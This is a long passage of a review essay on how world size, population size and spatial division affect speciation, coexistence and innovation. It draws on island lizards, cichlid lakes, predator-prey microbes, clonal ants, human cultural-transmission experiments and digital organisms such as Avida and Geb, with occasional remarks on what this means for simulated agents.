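Later work supports the effect of size but suggests that other factors matter too. Sabo, Finlay and colleagues (2010), in *The Role of Discharge Variation in Scaling of Drainage Area*, found that food chains in 36 North American rivers were longer where the river drained a larger area and shorter where its flow varied more or sometimes stopped. Takimoto and Post (2012), in *Environmental determinants of food-chain length*, combined the results of many studies and found significant average effects of both ecosystem size and productivity.

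### How much room a species needs to split

New ways of life often begin when one species splits into two. Anoles are good for studying how much space a split takes, because they live on almost every Caribbean island of any size. Losos and Schluter (2000), in *Analysis of an evolutionary species-area relationship*, used a family tree based on DNA to infer where each species arose. Two species on the same island probably split there if they are each other's closest relatives, and probably arrived separately if their closest relatives live elsewhere.

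On Caribbean islands larger than 3,000 km², more species of *Anolis* lizard arose by splitting than by arriving from elsewhere. According to Anole Annals' *Species Richness Patterns in Caribbean Anolis III* (2012), the ten species on Puerto Rico come from three ancestral lineages that split seven times. The researchers inferred no splits on the 143 islands smaller than 3,000 km².

The evidence that this is a hard limit is weaker than it looks. Only four of the study's 147 islands were above the threshold, and the smallest of those, Puerto Rico, has an area of 8,959 km², so the true threshold could be anywhere between 3,000 km² and that figure. Many of the small islands were also part of larger ones until the seas rose, which leaves little time for a lizard species to split, whereas anoles have lived on the large islands for more than 30 million years.

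Guadeloupe and Martinique are more informative because anoles have lived there for a long time without splitting into new species, even though both islands are fairly large, with rugged land and varied vegetation. Wong reports in *Big Islands, Bountiful Lizards* that Losos admitted he did not know why.

Extinction is one possible reason why lizards on small islands appear not to have split into new species. A family tree of living species leaves out those that died out, so these lizards may have split repeatedly and lost one of the two new species each time. There would then be a minimum island size for both species to persist, rather than for a split to occur. Losos and Schluter assumed that extinction was equally likely for species that arose on an island and species that arrived there.

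The larger islands also have lizards with different ways of life. Cuba has anoles that specialise in cave walls and in streams, and Hispaniola has one that lives among fallen leaves. As Losos points out, Jamaica and Puerto Rico surely have caves, streams and fallen leaves too, but no anole there has adapted to them. A lack of habitat therefore cannot explain why those two islands don't have these specialists.

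New species may take longer to appear on smaller islands, which would be a rate effect. Losos and Schluter thought that the number of species on the large islands was still rising. But Anole Annals reports that Rabosky and Glor found in 2010 that new species had been appearing ever more slowly, and that on every large island except Cuba they now only balanced extinctions. If Rabosky and Glor are right, more time alone would not give Jamaica as many species as Cuba.

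### Why some groups need more room than others

The space a species needs to split in two depends heavily on how far its members spread. If they regularly travel across an island and breed, their offspring mix the genes from both ends, which keeps the populations there from diverging. Kisel and Barraclough (2010), in *Speciation Has a Spatial Scale That Depends on Levels of Gene Flow*, tested this idea on 64 remote islands and island groups. For each kind of animal or plant, they looked for the smallest island or group in which a species had split.

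| Group | Smallest place with a split | Area (km²) |
|---|---|---|
| Land snails | Nihoa | 0.8 |
| Flowering plants | Lord Howe Island | 15 |
| Lizards | Rodrigues | 108 |
| Birds | Tristan da Cunha, or possibly Norfolk Island | 705, or 64 |
| Large moths and butterflies | Fiji | 141,200 |
| Bats | New Zealand | 416,400 |
| Carnivorous mammals | Madagascar | 587,713 |

Carnivorous mammals needed hundreds of thousands of times as much area as snails, though the areas of island groups include the sea between the islands.

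To measure mixing, the researchers collected genetic studies of populations living 10 to 100 km apart. Groups whose populations differed more genetically, and so mixed less, could split on smaller islands. These genetic differences explained 76% of the variation between groups in the minimum island size, but the analysis covered only eight groups, and the relationship was weaker for populations farther apart.

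Ferns were an exception, splitting as often on small islands as on large ones. This is probably because they often form new species by crossing two existing ones or by doubling their chromosomes. Either change can stop a new species from interbreeding with its parents, even when they grow side by side. The exception supports the explanation that island size matters because interbreeding prevents splits on small islands.

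These minimum areas are upper estimates, because biologists may yet find a split on a smaller island. They also vary within a group. Some lizards have split on an island of 108 km², but anoles apparently have not split on much larger ones.

For simulated agents, this suggests measuring the size of a world against how far its inhabitants move, as in the rock-paper-scissors model.

### Fish that split in the smallest lakes

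Cichlids, a family of freshwater fish, do not seem to need a minimum lake area to split into new species. Wagner, Harmon and Seehausen (2014) compared 46 African lakes in *Cichlid species-area relationships are shaped by adaptive radiations that scale with area*. Cichlids had split within half of the lakes, and these ranged from less than 1 km² to the size of Lake Victoria (68,800 km²).

Size still affected how many species there were. In lakes smaller than about 1,030 km², the number of species hardly depended on area. Above that size, doubling the area multiplied the number by about 2.4. The researchers suggest that some cichlid species can split without any distance between populations, which can happen in any lake, while others split only when populations live far apart, which happens more often in large lakes. A sharp change at a certain size therefore does not have to mean that something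 first becomes possible at that size.

*Ecological opportunity and sexual selection together predict adaptive radiation* (2012), by the same researchers, examines what makes cichlids split into new species after they reach a lake. Cichlids had colonised lakes more than 120 times without splitting, and had split a little over 30 times. Splits were more likely in deep, sunny lakes and among cichlids whose males and females differ in colour, a sign that mate choice is important. They were not more likely in lakes with a larger surface, although only large lakes had the groups with the most species. One reason for caution is that biologists know of many of the small lakes only because unusual cichlids live there.

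Jardim de Queiroz and colleagues found that larger Alpine lakes had more species in total, but only depth predicted the share of species that live nowhere else. Light, temperature and oxygen change quickly with depth, so a deep lake offers more varied conditions than a shallow one of the same area. Making a simulated world larger without making its conditions more varied might therefore have much less effect than the lake results suggest.

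### Area and everything that comes with it

Larger islands tend to be higher, older and more varied, so it is hard to tell what causes the differences between them. Kisel and Barraclough used statistical models to separate the effects of area, elevation, age and isolation. Area and elevation shared almost half of their variation in the data, but area remained the most consistent predictor across groups. Isolation also mattered, perhaps because fewer competitors reach remote islands.

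Such models need enough varied examples. The analysis of lizards on single islands had only 14 islands with species found nowhere else, and only three of those had splits. The margins of error were too large to separate the effects of the four factors. In the African lakes, the deeper lakes were often older too, so some of the effect attributed to depth may be due to age.

The effect of population size is even harder to isolate. A large island has room for distant populations to drift apart, but it also has more animals and so more chances for a useful mutation. Kisel and Barraclough had no population counts to separate these effects. They favour distance or differences between habitats as the explanation because splits depended so strongly on how far each group spreads. Islands therefore provide better evidence about the size of the world than about the number of agents in it.

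### Do larger societies have better tools?

In 2004, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that people in Tasmania lost some of their technological skills after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia, because their population was too small to maintain them.

The idea is that people try to copy the best toolmaker but usually do slightly worse. Let α be the typical shortfall and β the spread in how well the copies turn out. If the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer upper tail, the best of N copies beats a typical copy by about β(ln N + 0.577) on average. Skill improves from one generation to the next if this gain exceeds α, which requires a population larger than

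N* = e^(α/β − 0.577).

The critical population is about 230 people if the shortfall is six times the spread, and about 620 if it is seven times. Below the critical population, the best toolmaker in each generation is on average worse than the best in the generation before. This persistence threshold is higher for skills that are harder to copy.

*On the antiquity of language* suggests that the same reasoning may help explain why Neanderthals had simpler technology than the modern humans who replaced them in Europe, who were about ten times as numerous.

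Some comparisons between societies support a link between population size and the variety and complexity of tools. In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd reported that Pacific island societies with larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools and more complex ones. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* examined 40 small-scale groups that produced their own food. Population size explained 27% of the variation in the number of kinds of food-getting tools and 39% in the total number of parts in those tools. The risk of running out of food did not explain the pattern.

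Krist Vaesen and colleagues rejected the population-size explanation in a 2016 critique. One objection concerns Tasmania, the best-known example of a society losing complex technology. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* summarises the archaeological case that Tasmanians stopped making simple bone tools but went on to make more complex things, including stone tools, clothes and canoes. If so, they may not have lost complex technology. Comparisons among other hunter-gatherers did not support the theory either.

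The answer may also depend on what "complex" means. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, reran the models with the economist Herbert Simon's definition, which is based on how a thing's parts interact, and found that population size had much less effect. They also noted that the available evidence could not show which definition was right. *Complexity and technological evolution* argues that no existing dataset is good enough to test even the basic claim that technology becomes more complex over time.

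A larger population may also be a result of better technology rather than its cause. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* points out that inventions such as farming and medicine change how many people a society can support.

More recent work has not settled the dispute. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* (2023) lists population size as one possible predictor of how many tools a society has, alongside how much people move around, what resources they use and how quickly their environment changes.

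The number of people who effectively take part in passing on a skill may be a better measure than even an accurate count of the whole population. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* (2022) examines this effective number. If everyone on an island learns to build canoes from one master, their canoes will be much alike, however many people live there. The effective number also tends to fall when a few people have most of the social connections. Simulated agents that share one policy are an extreme case of a low effective number.

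## Laboratory experiments with microbes, mites, ants and people

In a laboratory, researchers can change the size of a world or its population while keeping almost everything else the same. They can also divide a world into parts without making it smaller. Microbes and mites are convenient because they go through many generations in a few months.

### Predators and prey

A predator that is too good at finding prey eats all of it and then starves. In *Experimental studies on predation*, Huffaker (1958) looked for conditions in which a predatory mite and its prey, a mite that feeds on oranges, would both survive. He laid out different numbers of oranges and rubber balls on trays. He also covered parts of the oranges with wax to control how much food they offered, as NIMBioS's *Predator-Prey Dynamics* explains.

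In simple layouts, the predators found and ate all the prey, then died out. Huffaker then added petroleum jelly barriers, which slowed the predators, and small sticks, from which the prey could drift away on silk threads. According to Macmillan's *Populations of consumers and consumed populations fluctuate in regular cycles*, both species then lasted through three cycles of growth and decline in eight months, because the prey kept reaching new oranges just ahead of the predators. But Huffaker changed both the layout and the amount of space, so his result does not show what space alone would do.

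In *The effects of space and enrichment on a predator-prey system*, Luckinbill (1974) varied the volume of water in which a predator and its prey lived. The predator was *Didinium*, a single-celled hunter, and the prey was *Paramecium*, which eats bacteria. In small volumes, the predators caught all the prey. In a large volume, they reduced the prey to a low density but could not catch them all, and both species survived.

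A large volume helps prey survive because it can hold a safe number of them even at low density. If predators reduce the prey to an average of one per 10 millilitres, a 5-millilitre dish has about a 61% chance of containing no prey, while a 50-millilitre dish has less than a 1% chance. Hunting works in the small dish until the prey run out, so this is a threshold for persistence.

Extra room was not enough to keep predator and prey coexisting when Luckinbill also added plenty of bacteria for the prey to eat. The well-fed prey supported so many predators that the predators caught all of them, even in the large volume. Reducing contact between the two species can help as much as adding room. In *Coexistence in laboratory populations of Paramecium aurelia and its predator Didinium nasutum* (1973), Luckinbill thickened the water with methyl cellulose. Predators then met prey less often, and the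 two species coexisted for longer.

### More room or divided room

Holyoak and Lawler (1996), in *Persistence of an extinction-prone predator-prey interaction through metapopulation dynamics*, separated the effect of more room from the effect of dividing it. They also used *Didinium*, but with a different single-celled prey. Some populations lived in a single container, and others in 9 or 25 small linked bottles with the same total volume as the larger single containers.

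| Habitat | Total volume | How long the predators lasted |
|---|---|---|
| One isolated bottle | 30 ml | 19 days on average |
| One large container | 270 or 750 ml | 70 days on average |
| 9 or 25 linked bottles | 270 or 750 ml | At least 130 days, when the experiment ended |

Enlarging the space raised the average from 19 days to 70, and dividing the enlarged space raised it to at least 130 days, or more than 400 predator generations.

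The independent-trials baseline shows how much of this comes from having more chances. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that the predators in each isolated bottle face the same risk of extinction every day and last 19 days on average. The last predators would then die out after an average of about 54 days in a set of nine isolated bottles and about 73 days in a set of 25. The large containers therefore did about as well as the same volume of isolated bottles would have. The linked bottles did much better. Even with 25 isolated bottles, the chance that predators would survive in any of them for 130 days is only about 3%.

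The links helped because the populations in the bottles did not all rise and fall together. Prey often died out in one bottle while thriving in another, and migrants later recolonised the empty bottle. Arriving prey helped both species survive, but arriving predators made the prey in a bottle more likely to die out. Only a small fraction of the animals moved in each generation. With much more movement, the bottles would probably have behaved like one large container.

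Linking only a few bottles is less reliable. In *Habitat patch arrangement and metapopulation persistence of predators and prey*, Holyoak linked two to four, and the predators lasted from 26 to 130 days. In a 1978 experiment with *Didinium* and another species of *Paramecium*, linking two compartments did not make the populations more stable, but linking several did. The number of semi-separate places may therefore matter more than the total volume. In a simulation, predators and prey might persist in a world of many rooms joined by narrow doors even if they would not in an open world of the same area.

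### Three strains of bacteria

In the rock-paper-scissors model, three strategies survive together if agents interact mainly with their neighbours and the grid is large enough. In 2002, biologists at Stanford and Yale used three strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* to test the effect of local interaction. The producer strain makes a poison that kills the sensitive strain. The resistant strain survives the poison and outgrows the producer strain, because carrying the poison genes slows the producer's growth. But resistance also slows growth, so the sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one. Each strain so beats one of the others and loses to the other.

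The researchers grew the three strains together in three environments for a week, or about 66 generations, and repeated each treatment three times. Every day, they moved a small sample to fresh food.

- **Undisturbed plate.** The bacteria grew on a jelly surface. The researchers pressed the plate onto velvet and then pressed a fresh plate onto the same velvet, which preserved the position of every patch.
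- **Mixed plate.** The bacteria grew on the same surface, but the researchers pressed each plate onto the velvet several times at different angles, which scrambled the patches.
- **Shaken flask.** The bacteria grew in liquid, where any cell could meet any other.

All three strains remained abundant on the undisturbed plates. In the flasks and on the mixed plates, the producers wiped out most of the sensitive cells, and the resistant strain then displaced the producers. By the end, the researchers could detect only the resistant strain.

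The flasks held as many cells as the plates, and the researchers transferred equal numbers each day, so population size cannot explain the different outcomes. The mixed plates also rule out the change from liquid to jelly as the cause. The outcome depended on whether the bacteria interacted only with their neighbours. On an undisturbed plate, producers advanced into sensitive patches while resistant cells advanced into producer patches, so no type took over the whole plate.

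A larger flask would make little difference. If the poison halved the number of sensitive cells in every generation, they would last only about ten generations longer in a flask with a thousand times as many cells. Some versions of the game let a large mixed population keep all three strategies, but these bacteria were not playing one of those versions.

The researchers stopped after one week, a short test of coexistence, because sensitive cells had begun to evolve resistance of their own. But a single droplet of bacteria can spread across nearly the whole plate in that time, so the strains did not survive merely because they had yet to meet. In the accompanying simulation on a grid of 250 by 250 cells, all three strains often lasted at least 10,000 generations when interactions were local, but never when every cell could affect every other.

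A large simulated population can likewise lose strategies if every agent can reach every other. A report that gives only the number of agents then omits the more important number, which is how many others each agent meets.

### Division of labour among identical ants

The cleanest evidence that roles can depend on group size comes from the clonal raider ant. Its colonies have no queen, and every worker can forage, care for larvae and lay eggs. Workers reproduce without mating, so workers in the same colony are almost genetically identical.

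Ulrich, Kronauer and Tokita (2019), in *Emergent division of labor among clonal ants*, describe an experiment that they and others published in *Nature* in 2018. The team formed colonies of 1 to 16 ants of the same age and genotype, 100 colonies in all according to The Scientist's *Image of the Day*. They marked each ant with coloured paint, filmed the colonies and used software to track which ants stayed with the larvae and which went out.

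Ants divided the work in groups as small as six. In larger groups, individual ants specialised more and differed more from one another. They also lived longer and had more offspring, and the offspring grew faster.

#### How identical ants could take on different roles

The researchers explained the roles with a response-threshold model, in which each ant has a fixed level of demand at which it tends to start a task. An ant with a low threshold for nursing, for example, responds when the larvae are only slightly hungry.

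Ulrich, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2021), in *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor*, set out the mathematics. Let s be the current demand for a task. It rises by a fixed amount δ at each time step and falls as ants work:

new s = s + δ − α × (share of the colony doing the task),

where α is how efficiently the ants work. An idle ant with threshold θ that notices the demand starts the task with probability

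s^η / (s^η + θ^η),

where η sets how sharply ants respond. Working ants stop at random.

Suppose η is 7 and two ants have thresholds of 8 and 12. When demand is 10, the first ant has an 83% chance of starting work and the second has a 22% chance. The first ant therefore does most of the work, which keeps demand too low to attract the second. When demand is 20, the chances are 99.8% and 97%, so the difference in thresholds has almost no effect.

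Group size matters because each ant is a smaller share of a larger colony. If one ant of a pair stops foraging, the pair may have no forager, and demand can soon climb so high that either ant will respond. If one ant in 16 stops, demand barely changes and stays at a level where the ants' different thresholds affect which of them respond, so the same ants keep doing the same tasks.

The researchers had expected to need a model in which ants influence one another directly, but a simpler model without that influence reproduced the results. It also led them to predict that conditions would be steadier in larger colonies, and their recordings matched the prediction. Small colonies often left the larvae unattended, while larger ones almost never did.

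This steadiness probably explains much of the improvement in survival and reproduction, but some of the steadiness would occur even without division of labour. If each ant independently spent half its time with the larvae, a group of four would leave them unattended about 6% of the time, and a group of 16 almost never. The experiment therefore does not show that specialisation itself made the larger colonies healthier.

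#### Whether six is a minimum

Ants can divide work in groups smaller than six. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Division of labour in colony defence in a clonal ant*, compared colonies of four and eight ants of the same species. They placed a dead ant of another species in each of 36 colonies three times and counted how often each resident tried to sting it. Even in groups of four, ants that were more aggressive in the second trial tended to be more aggressive in the third.

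Ants differed more from one another in groups of eight than in groups of four. A larger group is more likely to include an unusually aggressive ant, which could by itself explain the result, so the researchers repeatedly drew four ants at random from each group of eight. On their measure of variation, these samples typically scored between 0.92 and 1.17, while real groups of four averaged 0.82. Living in a larger group was therefore associated with greater differences between individuals, beyond the effect of sampling more of them.

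The threshold model has had mixed success in later tests. Ulrich, Kawakatsu and colleagues tracked 120 colonies, some of which mixed ants of different genotypes, ages or body sizes. If the ants differed only in their thresholds, mixing two types should have made their behaviour diverge. Ants of different sizes did diverge, but ants of different genotypes became more alike, and mixing ages had no clear effect. The researchers could explain all the results only by also letting the model's ants differ in efficiency and its larvae differ in how much work they required.

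Other models can also produce more specialisation in larger groups. In *Group size and labour demands determine division of labour*, Netz, Fawcett and colleagues (2025) simulated animals that get better at a task by doing it. A death in a small group can leave a task with nobody to do it, so another member has to switch. In a large group, a death has less effect on the balance of workers between tasks, and individuals can stay in their roles. Even animals that chose tasks purely by what the group needed switched fewer than 1.5 times in a lifetime on average, whereas they would have switched about 17 times if they had chosen at random between two tasks.

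Artificial agents that share one policy have no built-in differences in threshold, so they would need different memories, inputs or random choices to take on different roles. If each agent has its own policy, learning could create these differences, and a larger group could make them more stable.

Specialisation in the raider ants grew gradually with group size, so measurements from small groups could help predict what larger ones would do. Pharaoh's ants are harder to predict. Madeleine Beekman, David Sumpter and Francis Ratnieks reported in 2001 that small colonies forage individually, whereas colonies of many hundreds follow scent trails to food. A trail evaporates unless enough ants keep renewing it, so a colony that is too small can hardly sustain one. Colonies of intermediate size could forage either way, depending on whether they already had a trail.

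### A rare innovation in bacteria

In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from nearly identical ancestors. Every day, his team moves 1% of each population to a fresh flask, where it grows back to several hundred million cells. The bacteria live on glucose, but the liquid also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot eat when oxygen is present.

After about 31,500 generations, one of the twelve populations evolved cells that could eat citrate, and it then grew several times larger. None of the other eleven had evolved this ability when Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski described it in 2008. A researcher who had kept only six of the twelve populations would have had a 50% chance of missing it.

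Lenski's team had frozen samples of each population at regular intervals, so they could restart its evolution from different points. Citrate use evolved again in a few of the restarted populations, but only in those that began from samples taken at generation 20,000 or later. A population's history therefore had a strong effect on whether it evolved citrate use, evidently because earlier mutations had made the final step easier to reach or more useful.

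All twelve populations were about equally large, so the experiment did not compare population sizes. Its results are consistent with a rate effect, in which the time until a new strategy appears depends on the supply of mutations and on which mutations came first. Populations in larger flasks would have produced more mutations per generation, but the models of two-step strategies show that the wait would not necessarily have been proportionally shorter.

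The wait also depended on what the bacteria had to eat. In 2016, Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich reported growing *E. coli* with citrate as almost the only food. Citrate use evolved 46 separate times, sometimes in as few as 12 generations. No one could have predicted this from the number of cells and generations in the long experiment. If a strategy is missing from small simulations, changing the rewards might therefore reveal it much sooner than adding agents would.

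### Do larger groups of people keep harder skills?

Surveys of tools in Tasmania and the Pacific could not settle whether larger populations are better at keeping complex skills. Maxime Derex and colleagues tested the idea in 2013 with a computer game, described in Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. They put 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The students watched videos on making an arrowhead and a fishing net, then played 15 rounds, drawing one of the two each time. The net could earn more points but was harder to make.

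After each round, players saw how the others had scored and could study one other player's method. Larger groups were more likely to retain the ability to make the net and developed more effective designs, according to Science News' *Bigger numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures*. Every group began with instructions for the net, so the difference in retention looks like a persistence threshold.

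The fair comparison for one group of 16 is eight separate pairs working independently. If each pair had a 40% chance of keeping the net, at least one of the eight would keep it about 98% of the time, so it proves little if the group does better than a typical pair. Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the larger groups had performed worse.

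#### The paper-plane experiments

Caldwell and Millen (2010), in *Human Cumulative Culture in the Laboratory*, had already found no advantage for larger groups. They asked 300 people, in 30 chains of ten, to make paper planes that would fly as far as possible. Each person had five minutes to watch earlier members of the chain and five to build a plane, and earned ten pence for every metre it flew. In ten chains, newcomers learned from one person, in another ten from two, and in the remaining ten from three.

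The planes improved along the chains when people had one or two models to learn from. With three models, the improvement was not statistically significant, and the three conditions did not differ overall. Caldwell and Millen suspected that the participants had too little time. With three models, someone left and someone new arrived every 1 minute 40 seconds, and the finished planes on display changed just as often.

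*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) removed much of this problem by giving participants the same average time to study each plane. Its 543 participants either worked alone or learned from one, two or four people. Over eight generations, flight distance rose by 1.21 metres when participants learned from one person, rose by 0.22 metres with two and fell by 0.23 metres with four. Only the 1.21-metre rise was statistically significant.

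The larger groups did have better and more varied planes to copy at the start. But people who saw more planes copied them less accurately, possibly because they could not remember all the details. Participants who worked alone improved by 1.38 metres, but they built eight planes each while the others built only one, so the comparison is a poor test of the value of learning from others.

#### Why the results differ

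The two kinds of experiment differed in several ways.

| | Computer game | Paper planes (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes compared | Groups of 2 to 16 | One to three models |
| Attempts per person | 15 | One |
| Starting instructions | A video for each tool | None |
| Learning from others | Study one player's method | Watch all the models in a fixed time |
| Main question | Is a hard skill lost? | Do designs improve? |

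The range of sizes tested could explain part of the difference in results. In Henrich's model, having three people to copy instead of one adds about 1.1β to the expected advantage of copying the best person, where β is the spread in how well copies turn out. Increasing the group from 2 to 16 adds about 2.1β. The paper-plane experiment, which tested the smaller range, therefore had less chance of detecting an effect.

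How people chose whom to copy probably mattered more. The 2019 paper points out that players in the computer game could look up the scores and study only the most successful design, whereas people making planes had to look at everyone's. Henrich's model assumes that learners can find and copy the best person. Adding people does not help if learners have to divide their attention among more examples and copy each one badly.

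Two other experiments support this explanation in part. In 2013, Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues taught people image editing and knot tying, and found that having more people to learn from helped preserve both skills. Participants knew each teacher's score and tended to learn from the best one. In *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation* (2014), Kempe and Mesoudi gave people partly completed puzzles from the previous generation. The number of pieces solved rose over time for those who saw three puzzles, but not for those who saw one. Pieces solved by different people can be combined in the same puzzle, whereas features from three paper planes may not work together.

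A later computer experiment by Derex and a colleague varied how people were connected while keeping group size fixed. When everyone could see everyone else's work, people copied the same successful solutions, and the variety of ideas fell sharply. Partly connected groups kept more variety and produced complex solutions that fully connected groups never found. As with the linked bottles of predators and prey, dividing the group produced a result that group size alone had not.

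## Evolution experiments with digital organisms

A digital organism is a small program or neural network that copies itself with occasional random errors. The copies compete for something scarce, such as memory or processing time. The inland foragers of Bejjani and colleagues are one example.

Digital organisms evolve much faster than living ones. Lenski's bacteria go through six or seven generations a day, whereas *Evolution of Biological Complexity* describes populations of thousands of programs that go through a generation in a few seconds. Researchers can also start hundreds of worlds from the same program, vary only the number of organisms in each, and trace every ancestor of the most successful organisms.

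### Complexity in populations of ten

In a widely used system called Avida, each organism is a loop of instructions drawn from a set of 26. Some instructions copy the program into fresh memory and split off the copy. Once the world is full, each new copy replaces a random organism. Organisms that perform certain logic operations earn extra processing time, so they copy themselves faster. For example, an organism might read two binary numbers and output a 1 in each position where both have a 1.

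LaBar and Adami (2016), in *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*, used Avida to test whether large or small populations evolve more complex organisms. They rewarded nine logic operations and counted how many the fittest organism could perform at the end. Every population started from the same 15-instruction program, which contained only what it needed to copy itself. They ran 100 populations of each size for 250,000 generations. Copies could land anywhere in the world, regardless of where their parent was.

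| Organisms | Median number of operations | Populations that died out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 47 of 100 |
| 20 | 0 | 1 of 100 |
| 30 to 100 | 0 | None |
| 1,000 | 1 | None |
| 10,000 | 1 | None |

The medians exclude populations that died out. LaBar and Adami describe the smallest and largest populations as reaching similar complexity, though by this measure the smallest did better.

#### Two routes to longer programs

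Organisms that could perform more operations generally had longer programs. The median length was 35 instructions in populations of ten and 36 in populations of 10,000, and it was lowest in populations of around 50.

LaBar and Adami traced the ancestry of the fittest organisms and measured the effect of each added instruction. In populations of fewer than 100, many of the additions were slightly harmful and had spread by luck, but they made possible later changes that produced useful operations. In the largest populations, nearly all the additions were useful immediately. Such additions are rare, but 10,000 organisms make enough copies for some to occur.

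The advantage of small populations disappeared quickly as population size increased, because about 80% of additions to such a short program are fatal and the rest typically reduce fitness by 10% to 90%. In the Moran process, an addition that reduces fitness by 20% takes over a population of ten about 3% of the time, but takes over a population of 50 only about once in 280,000 times.

Populations of intermediate size also did worst in the models of fitness valleys. But those models assume that every route to the finished strategy includes a harmful step, whereas the large Avida populations mostly found routes without one.

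#### How far the result goes

Longer programs also collect more copying errors, which could have helped the small populations by producing more variants. LaBar and Adami tested this by holding the number of errors per program constant. The median in populations of ten then fell from four operations to two, still the highest of any population size, and none of these populations died out.

The advantage disappeared when deletions were nine times as common as additions. Programs in small populations no longer grew, and only the largest populations had a median above zero. LaBar and Adami also think small populations kept up only because the first program was so short. If it had contained spare instructions, large populations would probably have evolved new operations faster.

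Even so, this is the clearest counterexample to the idea that complex abilities require a large population. At least 27 of the 100 populations of ten survived and evolved four or more operations. Ten populations of this size, with 100 organisms in total, would therefore have about a 96% chance of producing an organism with four or more operations. The typical undivided population of 100 did much worse than this independent-trials baseline, producing no organism with even one operation.

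However, the populations of ten were prone to extinction. Those that died out had evolved long programs and accumulated so many harmful changes that none of their offspring could reproduce. LaBar and Adami suggest that a group of small populations might keep the benefit of small size with less risk of extinction.

The experiment also leaves out strategies that depend on other organisms. Each operation earned the same reward regardless of how many others performed it, and none required travel or a partner. The experiment therefore cannot show whether hunting in groups or fetching food from far away needs a large world.

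#### Other comparisons of population size

*Heterogeneous Adaptive Trajectories of Small Populations on Complex Fitness Landscapes* (Rozen, Habets and colleagues, 2008) compared small and large populations of simulated organisms and real bacteria. Small populations adapted less well on a simple food supply, but on a complex mixture of nutrients they could become fitter than large ones. In large populations, the rare mutations with the greatest immediate benefit nearly always spread, while small populations evolved along more varied paths, some of which led to higher fitness.

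In *A system for studying evolution of life-like virtual organisms*, simulated cells evolve networks of genes for taking in and processing nutrients. Fitness usually rose faster and levelled off higher in larger populations, but the benefit was substantial only up to about 1,000 organisms. Above that size, all populations evolved in much the same way.

Population size can also affect which of several workable designs evolves. *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations* uses a mathematical model and further Avida experiments to argue that small populations tend to evolve programs that do not easily deteriorate as slightly harmful mutations accumulate.

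### Larger worlds and larger brains

In Geb, a world designed by the computer scientist Alastair Channon, agents with neural networks move around a grid, fight and reproduce. Their genes determine how their networks develop. Nobody scores their behaviour, and an agent's success depends on the other agents. They have evolved to follow, flee from and mimic one another.

*Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb* (Channon, 2019) tests whether the most complex agent becomes more complex as the world grows. It measures complexity by the number of different genes involved in developing an agent's network.

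Channon varied the length of the world's sides and the maximum number of neurons per agent. The sides were 10, 20, 40 or 80 cells long, which allowed at most 100, 400, 1,600 or 6,400 agents. The neuron limits were 20, 40, 80 and 160. Channon ran each combination 20 times and averaged the results between time steps two million and three million.

Raising either limit alone brought smaller and smaller gains, but raising both together increased complexity across the whole range tested. The results closely fit the formula

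complexity = a + b × log(LM / (L + M)),

where L is the length of the world's sides, M is the neuron limit, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. (For the runs that varied only the world's length, the fit also multiplies L by a constant.)

Complexity grows with the logarithm of LM / (L + M), so it rises by the same amount each time that ratio doubles. With 20 neurons, lengthening the world from 20 cells to 80 raises the ratio only from 10 to 16, and no world, however long, can raise it above 20. Increasing both neurons and cells from 20 to 80 raises the ratio from 10 to 40. For learning agents, this suggests that a small network could hide the benefits of a large world.

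Because growth is logarithmic, each equal step in complexity requires doubling both limits. Doubling the length of the world quadruples the number of agents it can hold, so if the pattern continued, ten more steps beyond the 80-cell world would require room for about 6.7 billion agents. Channon concludes that evolving anything as complex as natural organisms in a feasible time will almost certainly require a system whose complexity grows faster with size.

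Part of the benefit could come from having more agents to choose from, since the most complex of 6,400 agents will usually be more complex than the most complex of 400. Channon rejects this explanation because enlarging the world alone did not keep raising the maximum complexity. But the neuron limit may have capped every agent's complexity, so that adding agents could not raise the maximum. A better test would compare the most complex agent in one 80 by 80 world with the most complex across 16 separate 20 by 20 worlds, using the same neuron limit.

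More genes also do not necessarily mean new strategies. Channon acknowledges that the behaviour of Geb's agents is hard to interpret beyond a few basic patterns, so it is unclear whether the larger worlds produced any strategies that the smaller ones did not.

### Why a grid can help evolution

A world's layout can matter even when the number of organisms stays the same. Some of the best evidence comes from experiments in coevolution, where two populations adapt to each other. One population consists of possible solutions to a problem, and the other consists of tests that judge them. Unlike in Avida and Geb, the researchers score both populations, rewarding solutions for passing tests and tests for defeating solutions.

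Pagie and Mitchell (2002), in *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search*, evolved rules for deciding whether a row of 149 ones and zeros has more ones or more zeros. A rule repeatedly updates each digit based only on that digit and the three on either side. The row should end up as all ones if it started with more ones, and all zeros otherwise.

The researchers placed 900 rules and 900 test rows on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each rule faced the nine nearest tests and competed with the eight nearest rules. When the tests evolved, 86 of 100 runs produced a high-quality rule, compared with only two when the tests were random.

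Many mediocre rules used a shortcut, treating a long block of ones as a sign that the whole row was mostly ones. Evolving the tests helped because they came to include long blocks of ones in rows that were mostly zeros, which defeated these rules and favoured better rules.

#### Mixing the populations

Both versions of that experiment used a grid, so it does not show whether the grid mattered. An earlier study of the same task, *Information integration and red queen dynamics in coevolutionary optimization*, compared populations that stayed in place with populations that the researchers thoroughly mixed. Good rules evolved in those that stayed in place.

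In the mixed populations, the most common rules and tests changed in a repeating cycle. When most tests had more zeros, rules that always output "zeros" took over. Tests with more ones then spread, and rules that always output "ones" replaced the others. Biologists call this *Red Queen dynamics*, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must keep running to stay in the same place. As with the three strains of bacteria, mixing changed the outcome without changing the number of competitors.

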